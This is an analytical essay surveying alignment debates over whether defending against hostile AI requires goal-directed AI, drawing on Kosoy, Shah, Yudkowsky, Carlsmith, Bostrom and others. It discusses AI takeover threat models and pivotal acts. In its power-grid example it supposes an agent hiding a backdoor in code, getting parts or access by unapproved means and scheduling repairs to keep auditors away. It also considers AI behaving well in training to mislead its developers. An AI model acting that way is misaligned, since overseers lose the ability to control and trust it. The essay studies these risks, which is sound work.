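Shah wondered whether Kosoy was assuming that the AI must carry out its plans itself, an assumption he found plausible but not necessary. Kosoy answered that it makes little difference who carries them out. If people cannot understand a plan and follow it blindly, they are in effect an extension of the AI. If they can understand it, they can review it and then just as well let the AI carry it out.

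She is mostly right about plans that nobody understands. Suppose the planner's proposal for the grid includes 40,000 lines of new code for the controllers, and no engineer can check it in time. If the code contains a hidden way in for an attacker, the engineers will install it just as the autonomous agent would. They can still stop after 20 substations if those behave strangely. This protects them from mistakes that show up early, but not from code that works normally until a date two years away.

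Her argument is weaker for plans that people do understand, because approving a plan does not mean approving everything an agent might do to complete it. The engineers might understand and approve a plan to replace every controller that accepts updates from anyone, starting with those that serve hospitals, only for the manufacturer of the new controllers to go bankrupt in month nine. Engineers carrying out the plan themselves would request a new plan and review it. An agent with authority to finish the job would improvise, and it might get parts or access by means that nobody had approved. The government could require the agent to stop and ask before departing from the plan, but then people would again make the important decisions, much as they do with the planner.

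Reviewers can also understand a plan only in part. The engineers might understand each of 600 work orders and still not notice that together they give one supplier remote access to the whole grid. Kosoy's two cases are the ends of a range, and a long plan for a complicated system will probably fall between them. Review then gives some protection, and the amount depends on the reviewers' skill, their time and whether they can test the steps separately.

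Kosoy also mentioned, though it concerned her less, that an AI allowed to act can handle more information and react faster. This could be decisive on the power grid, where an intruder may do its damage before people can agree on a response. But reacting quickly does not require a two-year goal. The government could let a simple program disconnect any substation that shows signs of an intrusion, and leave the longer plan to the engineers.

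### Whether powerful plans are dangerous in themselves

In late 2021, Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, discussed systems that only state plans. They agreed that making a plan with a very large impact requires reasoning about consequences, including searching for ways around obstacles. Shah conceded that keeping the AI from executing its plans does not solve the problem, but he argued that it raises the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. His reason was that a deadly plan must be complicated enough that the people carrying it out do not realize where it leads. He thought there was a meaningful chance that measures like this would prevent extinction until AI could help with a "pivotal act", an action that stops careless developers from destroying the world.

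Yudkowsky did not consider this a significant improvement. He argued that if people can save the world by following an AI's plans, those plans are powerful enough to be lethal, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for this makes no strategic difference. He thought optimists avoided this choice by being vague about what their AI would do. They imagine it giving instructions for building molecular machines when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

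Shah suggested, for example, that an AI could describe in ordinary words what the parts of a neural network do, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for situations in which another AI would misbehave. Yudkowsky had considered similar ideas and expected them to fall short. He argued that people might use better tools for reading an AI's reasoning to discover that it was planning to kill everyone, and still have no way to make it stop. Shah concluded that they disagreed more about how hard alignment is than about AI assistance.

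A plan for securing the power grid could be very valuable and still be one that engineers can check, so it need not be either lethal or useless, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. Engineers already know how to do most of the work, they can test updates on spare equipment, and they can recover from a mistake at one substation. The plan would not be a pivotal act, though, since a secure grid does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against a defense that depends on one extraordinary plan than against one made up of many ordinary projects.

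*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives another reason to think it matters little who acts on a plan. It uses the example of a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values because those values are complicated. This is true before any agent has chosen a plan. A researcher who asks an oracle for 100 plans may expect about half of them to be reasonable, but might have to read an enormous number to find a good one, and might not recognize it.

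Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky on the same subject, replied that this argument would apply equally well to beating a grandmaster at chess, yet chess programs find winning moves without seizing resources. Another participant defended the argument even for chess, suggesting that an oracle looking for the surest route to victory might tell its user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, to hint that the user knew about an affair there. Ngo agreed that more agentic systems would do better at such tasks, but said they aren't necessary for doing very well.

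Ngo therefore wanted to know which tasks the argument covers. His examples ranged from playing chess to taking over the galaxy. He was willing to concede that it covers taking over the galaxy, but he guessed that it fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in pure mathematics.

One participant suggested that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it is connected to the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should not lie at tasks half as difficult, or ten times as difficult. Another participant said that nobody knows where the line lies, but guessed that building a successful company in a competitive industry is on the dangerous side, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general.

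The grid involves tasks on both sides of this rough line. A program that schedules repairs can be limited to types of work that engineers have approved, much as a chess program searches only among legal moves. A program that plans against an intelligent attacker has to consider deception and surprise, and its permitted moves are much harder to list in advance.

The oracle avoids much of this danger as long as the questions are small. To find out which controllers accept updates from anyone, it has to search for a fact rather than a plan. But if the engineers asked it what to do for the next two years, its answer would be a plan with the same risks as the planner's. If they ask only small questions, they have to do most of the planning themselves, and Kosoy doubts that this would be competitive.

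### Carlsmith's intermediate position

Joe Carlsmith's position allows AI to work toward long-term outcomes but does not depend on giving it the right long-term values. He set it out in an essay for his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that current training methods produce AI with strange drives, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with such drives would destroy humanity.

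Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange, and that if an AI pursued even slightly wrong values to an extreme, the resulting world would probably be worthless to people. But he thinks people should build AI of intermediate capability that follows instructions safely, rather than an AI they would trust to run the world without correction. He thinks they should then use its work to improve the situation, above all by making the next generation of AI safe.

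The safety of these systems would depend mostly on what they refuse to do, such as deceiving people or resisting being shut down. Carlsmith suspects that refusals like these can tolerate more error than long-term goals. An AI with a slightly odd idea of what a cat is can still identify cats in nearly all photographs. If it searched for the most cat-like image possible, the oddities would matter much more. Deciding whether an action breaks an instruction seems to him more like identifying cats. He presents this as an intuition and asks for more rigorous arguments.

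Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AI systems to work toward outcomes years away, but he sees little commercial demand for AI that tries to shape the indefinite future. An AI could also pursue a long-term outcome solely because its instructions require it, while other copies of the same AI follow different instructions. This is close to the weak goal-directedness that Kosoy expects of aligned AI. Carlsmith thinks AI with only short-term aims could be very useful for many other jobs, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behavior.

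On this view, the government might even use the autonomous agent for its power grid, with instructions to secure the grid within two years, never obstruct an auditor, and give up all its access at the end. But auditors may slow the work down, so the agent's task gives it a reason to look for ways around the rule. It might schedule the most disruptive repairs for the days when auditors are due, which would keep them away without technically obstructing them. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

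The agent must also give the rule the right weight. It would break a rule with too little weight whenever the stakes were high enough, but too much weight might make it stop work over the slightest chance of inconveniencing an auditor. Carlsmith considers these the two biggest problems for AI that pursues long-term outcomes under constraints, and his best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea.

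He would therefore also restrict what the AI can do. The government could give the agent access to one region of the grid at a time, with passwords that expire every week. A moderately capable agent might then find no practical way to take over the grid, so it would have less temptation to resist. A far more capable agent might find a way past these limits.

An AI might still behave well during training just to mislead its developers. Even an honest AI might behave differently the first time it has a real opportunity to seize power, because its developers could not safely give it that opportunity in training.

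Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that existing models follow instructions fairly well, even in situations unlike their training. He observes that when they have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as completing a task, rather than to pursue an alien long-term goal. The breach of July 2026 fits this pattern. But an agent with access to a national power grid could do great damage for equally understandable reasons.

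Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AI from seeking power. He wants people to use the earlier systems to find a better approach quickly. His plan can work only if AI of intermediate capability is useful enough to make a real difference, and if people have time to use it before someone builds an AI that it cannot help them control.

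## Scenario analysis of what a defender must do and how capable it must be

Whether a defense needs goal-directed AI depends largely on what the defense has to achieve. Stopping every developer from ever building a dangerous AI may take plans that no person could make. Making an AI takeover too difficult might take thousands of ordinary measures, such as safer software and faster vaccine production, which people could plan with some help. Nobody yet knows which of these the world will need, so researchers work through scenarios. A scenario can show what follows from its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

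### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from a battery, some metal and some glass, instead of needing several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without hinting at the reason. Governments could have closed every physics department, but some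 of the expelled students would have guessed why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have been willing to confiscate the world's glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and many more cities would have been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than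 half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

A widely known recipe for an AI that could seize power would resemble the easy bomb, because a single careless developer might be enough. Persuading developers to be more careful would then help less than one might expect. Bostrom makes a similar point about people who want to cause destruction. Depending on the technology, devastation might require only one such person or thousands. He suggests treating the number required as roughly equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. If the possibilities span six factors of ten, halving the number of dangerous people reduces the risk by about (log₁₀ 2)/6 ≈ 5%. If they span three, the risk falls by about 10%. Both figures match Bostrom's own estimates.

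Other partial measures, such as restricting materials or developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, work against some threats and fail against others. Bostrom finds only two general remedies, and some threats require both. One is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. The other is policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can demand an explanation or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

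Kosoy compares the extreme plans she thinks a defense requires to Bostrom's case for mass surveillance. The comparison supports her premise that protection may mean changing the world drastically. But the AI in Bostrom's Panopticon only has to recognize suspicious behavior. Governments have the long-term aim, design the system and decide what to do with its reports, so the comparison doesn't support the premise that AI must do the planning.

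The Panopticon is also a way to catch people. Its officers could notice a group preparing to train a dangerous AI, because the cameras would show everything the group typed. But an unaligned AI that was already running would not wear a tag, and it might break into the surveillance network. Defenders would then need something other than surveillance of humans.

Timing is also a problem, because Bostrom expects such a system to take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the danger. Even clear warnings do not always lead to action. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but its existence would make oppression easier. People with a pernicious ideology could also take control of a world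 government and never allow an alternative. Bostrom does not judge whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as people can. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Weaker and weaker actors gain this ability because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Restraint by every powerful actor would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

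Yudkowsky therefore thinks that building a safe but weak AI achieves little, because it would not stop another company from destroying the world with an unaligned one six months later. He argues that someone has to use a powerful AI to perform a pivotal act, one that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI. He imagines an AI that builds microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips. He does not recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

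His safety standard is low, since he would accept an AI that carried out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he believes that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. People cannot carry out the act now without AI, partly because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are.

This reasoning overlooks tasks that people know how to do but cannot do fast enough. Inspecting every large data center in the world, for example, would take a great many inspectors. An AI no cleverer than a good inspector could make it practical if developers ran a hundred thousand copies. The opponents could run copies too, as Yudkowsky would point out, so extra copies help only if the defenders start with more computing power, more money or the law on their side.

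The way some researchers define "pivotal" also makes modest defenses look worse. They deliberately reserve the word for events that transform the situation by themselves, and exclude anything that merely adds to many other helpful efforts. They sensibly want to stop people from calling every convenient project vital. But a defense made of a thousand contributions could then succeed without any of them counting as pivotal, and someone who looks only for single acts would miss it.

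People also use the term "pivotal act" for two different tasks. A commenter on the essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that some use it to mean gaining control of the world forever, while others mean preventing any other AGI from gaining control in the foreseeable future, which the commenter thought might be much easier. Kosoy avoids the term because it carries too many assumptions and invites unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defense takes.

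The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the idea on other grounds in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continued after someone built a safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. He denied that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

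Critch also argued that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward everyone else, and these people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or trust new colleagues. If they obtain a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them. Competitors who learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, will fear for their own safety and take more risks to get ahead.

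However, Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy computing hardware in an emergency, for instance with devices that disable electronics without an explosion. He objects to AI developers preparing to do this themselves. If he is right, people could build the most forceful part of a defense in advance with ordinary engineering, and a legitimate authority could decide when to use it.

Yudkowsky thought Critch's proposal was obviously impossible in practice. As an easier test, he challenged Critch to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. In the discussion of Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that he chose the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these measures are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening. Christiano shares some of this pessimism.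 In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that even if everyone agreed about the risk from AI, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

Critch's critics have a strong point about political will, but it applies to their own plan too. One person asked what would stop the nearest government from arresting the team and confiscating its AGI as soon as it acted. A team without government support would need an AI able to defeat governments, which is much harder to make safe than one that helps them.

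### Friendly AI against hostile AI

If nobody performs a pivotal act, AI that follows its owners' instructions might still fail to protect them. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, AGI would spread to more and more owners and would soon be able to improve itself. The owners would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back but each has a reason to attack. They could not build trust over repeated rounds, because the first attacker would probably win by hiding while its AGI rapidly became smarter and better armed. Its author later concluded that the first groups to control AGI would foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes had reached similar conclusions in a 2022 analysis of why friendly AGIs may fail to stop hostile ones.

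The law is one reason defenders are at a disadvantage. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked computers, pay people with stolen money and blackmail officials. A security company's AI can legally do little outside its clients' own systems. An AI working for the police can act only within its own country and only once someone has broken a law, which may be too late if the hostile AI gains power through persuasion. An army's AI could start a war by acting abroad. But defenders can openly use money, staff and computing power, and can ask the authorities for help.

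Attackers can also choose where to attack. If winning in one area, such as biological weapons, is enough to take over, excellent defenses in other areas will not stop them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that strength in some areas can compensate for weakness in others, as it often has in war. A critic could not see how good computer security would make up for a weakness against engineered diseases. It might help keep a hostile AI out of the laboratories that synthesize DNA, but it would not help people once the disease had spread.

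None of these disadvantages comes from a lack of goals. An AI whose final goal was to protect humanity would have just as many weak points to guard, and it would face the same laws unless its owners let it break them. Goal-directed planning could make the defenders faster and more inventive, but it would not give them the authority to act or vaccine factories that had not been built.

### Many modest measures

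Other writers expect a defense to consist of many such improvements. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that a world safe against AGI must first be safe against ordinary cyberattack, since every rule that constrains an AGI will depend on computers that it could otherwise break into. They say engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which gives each program only the specific permissions it needs, so an attacker who takes over one program can do little with it.

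The main obstacle is adoption, because the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on foundations that nobody can secure. Peterson and colleagues suggest growing a secure system inside the existing one until it can take over, much as cities make buildings safer in earthquakes by requiring owners to reinforce them when they renovate. They consider it wishful thinking to expect a crisis to speed this up, because after a major breach organizations are more likely to spend extra on familiar methods that cannot work than to risk unfamiliar ones that could. AI that writes software cheaply could make rebuilding cheaper, but organizations would still have to want to rebuild.

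They also question whether a defense should have a designed goal. They argue that civilization is already a superintelligence made of people and machines, and that it has no utility function. To the extent that its members deal with each other voluntarily, it tends toward arrangements that benefit some people and harm nobody. They would rather strengthen this tendency than replace it with an AI that pursues a goal. But by their own account, civilization has reacted weakly to cyberattacks, so its lack of a single goal does not make it a good defender.

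One of their more ambitious proposals is an "active shield" against weapons built atom by atom. The idea comes from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who has since argued that a world that prepares need not be vulnerable to takeover by superintelligent AI. The shield would be a network of automated systems that watch the world and each other, and immediately use force against any that malfunction. The systems would reveal private information to people only when it met criteria agreed beforehand. The shield would be less open to abuse than Bostrom's Panopticon, but it would still hold an effective monopoly of force. Its parts could follow fixed rules without pursuing goals of their own, but it would be difficult to write rules that a cleverer opponent could not exploit.

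Buterin thinks pessimists underestimate how much defenses will improve. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario in which competition between the United States and China ends with AI killing everyone. He notes that even in the bad version of that future, people can expect AI to have cured cancer and aging by 2029. He finds it implausible that nobody in such a world would have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments against any new infection. He asks what would happen if defenders also gained the extraordinary powers that the scenario gives its AI.

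Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that he would agree if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the unaligned ones, but asked what would happen if all the superintelligences were unaligned. Another commenter added that AI systems planning a takeover could fail to produce a crucial defensive technology, or produce a poor version. Having many AI companies might not help, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Buterin's argument therefore depends on people having some advanced AI they can trust. That AI could be a narrow tool for designing vaccines, but it would have to be nearly as good at biology as the attacker.

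Someone who has often argued with Yudkowsky about pivotal acts says it would be enough for AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI could. Most of humanity could then hold its own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. The defense would have to be larger than its opponent, but would not have to be better at anything. AI would also help to negotiate and enforce agreements and to make later AI systems safe.

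A defense that relies on having many defenders works only if no opponent can get far ahead. Buterin explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI's capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

Suppose an AI's capability *x* grows at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *x*². Its capability at time *t* is then *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*), where *x*₀ is the starting value. An AI that starts at 1.1 is 10% ahead of one that starts at 1. By *t* = 0.9, the leader is 11 times as capable, having reached 1.1/0.01 = 110 while the follower has reached 1/0.1 = 10. In Buterin's worst case, one developer discovers something that immediately multiplies its power, and uses it to make all the other discoveries first.

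People who have followed this debate for years still disagree about which kind of growth to expect. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one side pointed out that developers were already using AI heavily in their research and that the sudden jump Yudkowsky predicted had not happened. The other side was not surprised, because people were still the bottleneck. One participant reported that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of gradual progress, now gave it only a 40% chance. He defines gradual progress as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

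### Kosoy's three worlds

Kosoy described three possible worlds that differ in how capable a hostile AI must be to gain a strategic advantage. She first distinguished two kinds of planner. An *intrinsically* goal-directed system starts with all the components it needs to produce good plans. An *extrinsically* goal-directed system, such as an oracle that predicts what a team of experts would recommend after a year of study, tries to learn those components by emulating humans.

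Emulating a person briefly, on a limited subject, requires much less capability than emulating someone at length, in detail and faster than real time. Let *e*₁ be the capability required for the first, *e*₂ the capability required for the second, and *s* the lowest capability at which an AI can gain a strategic advantage.

| World | Condition | Kosoy's own design, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning | A defender that emulates people |
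|---|---|---|---|
| A | *s* is below *e*₁ | In trouble, though perhaps not fatally | Arrives too late |
| B | *s* is between *e*₁ and *e*₂ | Viable | Arrives too late |
| C | *s* is at or above *e*₂ | Viable | Viable if it is ready before any hostile AI |

Kosoy's design learns from its user's answers, so it presumably must be able to predict a person at least briefly. In World A, a cruder AI that cannot predict people at all might already have won. In World B, her design could succeed, but a defender that relies on long emulations could not. World C is the only one in which people could leave the rest of the safety problem to systems that emulate humans.

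Even there, Kosoy expects such systems to lose to an unaligned, intrinsically goal-directed AI that arrives before the defense is finished. The hostile AI would use its computing power more efficiently and could take more risks. A human mind running at high speed might still need more experience than necessary to learn something new. A hostile AI could manipulate a system that predicts the future if the system tried to predict a future which that AI controlled. Kosoy's own design would also be at a disadvantage because it is cautious, but she expects it to complete a defense sooner.

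Kosoy has doubts about emulation partly because a model that learns to imitate human answers has to get the style and spelling right as well as the facts, and its training treats all of these as equally important. Imitating people well enough to do a task is therefore harder than doing the task. This is a good reason to expect hostile AI to become dangerous before emulation becomes very accurate, which would rule out World C. There is also some evidence against World A, since language models can already imitate people in short written exchanges and no AI has gained a strategic advantage. That evidence counts only if the imitation is accurate enough for Kosoy's purpose.

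The capability *s* depends on the world as well as the AI. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and coordinated. Cheap computing power would therefore lower *s*. Secure software, stocks of protective equipment and limits on how many copies an AI can run would raise it. Modest measures like these could turn World B into World C, even if they could never stop a superintelligence by themselves.

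Shah did not accept that everything depends on emulation. His usual example of a planner without goals is Google Maps, which does not emulate anyone. Kosoy's table covers her own design and systems that learn to plan from people, but not defenses built from narrow tools. For those, *s* should be compared with the capability at which the tools become good enough.

### How much slower a safer defense can be

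Even where a safer defense could work, it must be ready in time, which limits how large its competitiveness penalty can be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a goal-directed AI could complete a defense in 10 months and that a hostile rival will arrive in 18. A safer alternative that takes *k* times as long needs 10*k* months, so it succeeds only if 10*k* ≤ 18, or *k* ≤ 1.8.

If governments delay the rival by 6 months while work on the defense continues, the condition becomes 10*k* ≤ 24 and the limit on *k* rises to 2.4. An alternative that takes twice as long would then succeed, though it would have failed without the delay. But if the delay also stops the defenders' work for 6 months, the limit stays at 1.8. A pause in training the most powerful models would therefore help a defense built with existing models much more than one that depended on the next generation.

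Nobody will know in advance when the rival will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between month 12 and month 24, and the alternative takes 15 months. The alternative then has a 9/12 = 75% chance of finishing first. The goal-directed defense always finishes first, but if it has a 20% chance of having the wrong goals, it succeeds only 80% of the time and is slightly the better choice. Delaying the rival by one month raises the alternative's chance to 10/12, or about 83%, and makes the alternative the better choice.

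The calculation assumes that the alternative is slower but otherwise adequate. If the alternative lacks an ability that the defense requires, as Kosoy believes, it will never finish, however long the delay.

### Prevention by agreement or delay

If governments could keep everyone from building dangerous AI, nobody would need an AI to defend against it. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists four ways a race to build AGI can end. An agreement or an outside force could stop it, one competitor could win and stop the others, the competitors could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time.

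Aguirre argues that the first to build AGI must also disable its rivals to win, because otherwise they will soon have AGI too. The rivals know this, so a government that saw another close to such power would fear losing its own and have a strong motive to steal or destroy the AI. The conflict might start with sabotage of data centers or chip factories and grow into a catastrophic war between countries with nuclear weapons. Aguirre concludes that no existing institution could house such an AI without inviting attack.

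This is a serious objection to a single, very powerful AI defender, even one with perfect goals, because other governments could not verify those goals and might dislike them even if they could. The objection is much weaker against better software or vaccines, which protect one country without threatening another.

Aguirre would prefer that people stop the race, which would require governments to restrain their companies and cooperate with each other to an unprecedented degree. Each side now fears that the other will rush ahead if it stops. An agreement would also have to last. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling, inspectors could start by watching a few huge data centers but would eventually have to watch ordinary offices, and enforcement would come to resemble Bostrom's Panopticon. Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent. Only nine states have them,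 in part because of treaties, but it helps that the materials are rare and that inspectors can recognize the facilities.

Early talks between the United States and China were much less ambitious. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding does not limit how capable an AI either country may build.

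A company can also slow down by itself, but if its competitors keep working, a long pause may delay dangerous AI only briefly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company stops training its next model for six weeks and this delays the hostile rival by three days.

The limit on *k* then rises from 1.8 to 1.81. If every developer had paused and the rival had lost the full six weeks, the limit would have risen to about 1.94. The company still gets six extra weeks for its own safety work, which could matter more than the three days if people will have to defend against its next model or rely on it for the defense.

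## What theorems about rational choice and power-seeking establish

Scenarios rest on guesses about how future AI will behave, so some researchers have looked for more certain answers in mathematics. They hoped to prove that any sufficiently intelligent system acts as if it had goals, or that almost any system with goals seeks power. The first result would rule out a capable defender without goals, and the second would make a defender with goals dangerous almost regardless of what the goals were.

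### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of outcome *A*, a 20% chance of *B* and a 30% chance of *C*. The agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
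2. Transitivity: if it prefers lottery *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, it prefers *L* to *N*.
3. Continuity: if it prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, it likes some mixture of *L* and *N* exactly as much as *M*.
4. Independence: mixing *L* and *M* with the same lottery *N*, in the same proportions, does not change which mixture it prefers.

We can then assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected (probability-weighted average) utility. If *A*, *B* and *C* have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the lottery above has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6, so the agent prefers it to getting *B* for certain. The theorem mainly provides a compact way to describe choices. Ten outcomes can form infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice among them, and the theorem doesn't limit what those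 numbers are.

The usual reason for meeting the conditions is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the process, which economists call a money pump.

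This pump exploits only intransitive preferences. Writers on AI often go further and cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility risks choosing a strategy when a better one is available. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no such theorems exist.

Completeness illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one but cannot rank either against a banana. It might swap the fresh apple for the banana, then the banana for the bruised apple, and end up worse off. It can avoid this without ranking everything if it never accepts anything worse than what it has already given up. The essay's author answered "Working on it" when a commenter challenged them to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb.

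### Any behavior maximizes something

Even an agent that meets all four conditions may have no goal that a person would recognize. A utility function can reward whatever a system does, as the falling rock illustrates. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* applies this to a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. Shah sets *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. A robot that constantly twitches then earns a point at every step for making the twitch its policy specifies, and any other behavior earns less. No trader can exploit the robot, because it never gives up anything it preferred to keep.

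The construction needs a small change if the robot can be destroyed. Suppose its tenth twitch will tip it into a canal and destroy it, so following the schedule earns 10 points. Skipping that twitch and making the next 90 correctly would earn 9 + 90 = 99, so following the schedule would no longer be the best policy. A commenter who had worked on an earlier version of the construction fixed this by awarding no points after the first departure from the policy. Skipping the twitch then earns 9 points, one fewer than following the schedule.

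The construction works because the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, the traveler has wasted money and is back at the start, but if they are whole histories, the traveler may have wanted to visit Paris. One commenter argued that snapshots are the relevant case and that Shah's construction fails there. Shah replied that there may be good reasons to expect an AI to have preferences about states of the world, but that someone has to argue for them separately because they don't follow from the theorem.

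Shah also proposed that sound arguments about the danger of AI should still work in a universe where an AI can predict everything with certainty. The conditions about lotteries would have almost no content there. The remaining condition would be that an agent that chooses *A* over *B* and *B* over *C* also chooses *A* over *C*, which isn't enough to deduce human extinction.

Kosoy thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On her reading, Yudkowsky assumes that an agent is goal-directed and concludes that expected utility is the right way to model it. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot also assumes goals, since he defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Kosoy doubted that the theorem provides a good enough model even of goal-directed agents. Her own theory of learning barely resembles maximizing expected utility,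 and she took Shah's point as a reason to look for better assumptions.

### Pressure toward goals

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but argues that people need to know which behaviors are likely. A consideration can make a behavior such as twitching very unlikely without making it impossible.

She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside a system. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably settle the conflict and drive off.

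Her more realistic example is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. The program could be interpreted as wanting exactly this sequence, but if it really wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them inconsistently from one decision to the next, it is wasting at least $52 a year by its own standards. The program may have reason to correct itself, its makers have reason to correct it, and a more consistent competitor may replace it.

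Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average. A program that will trade anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a rate of about 12, and much less likely to start preferring one particular sequence of red and blue balls. After the correction, its goal is roughly the same, but it wastes less and so pursues that goal more forcefully.

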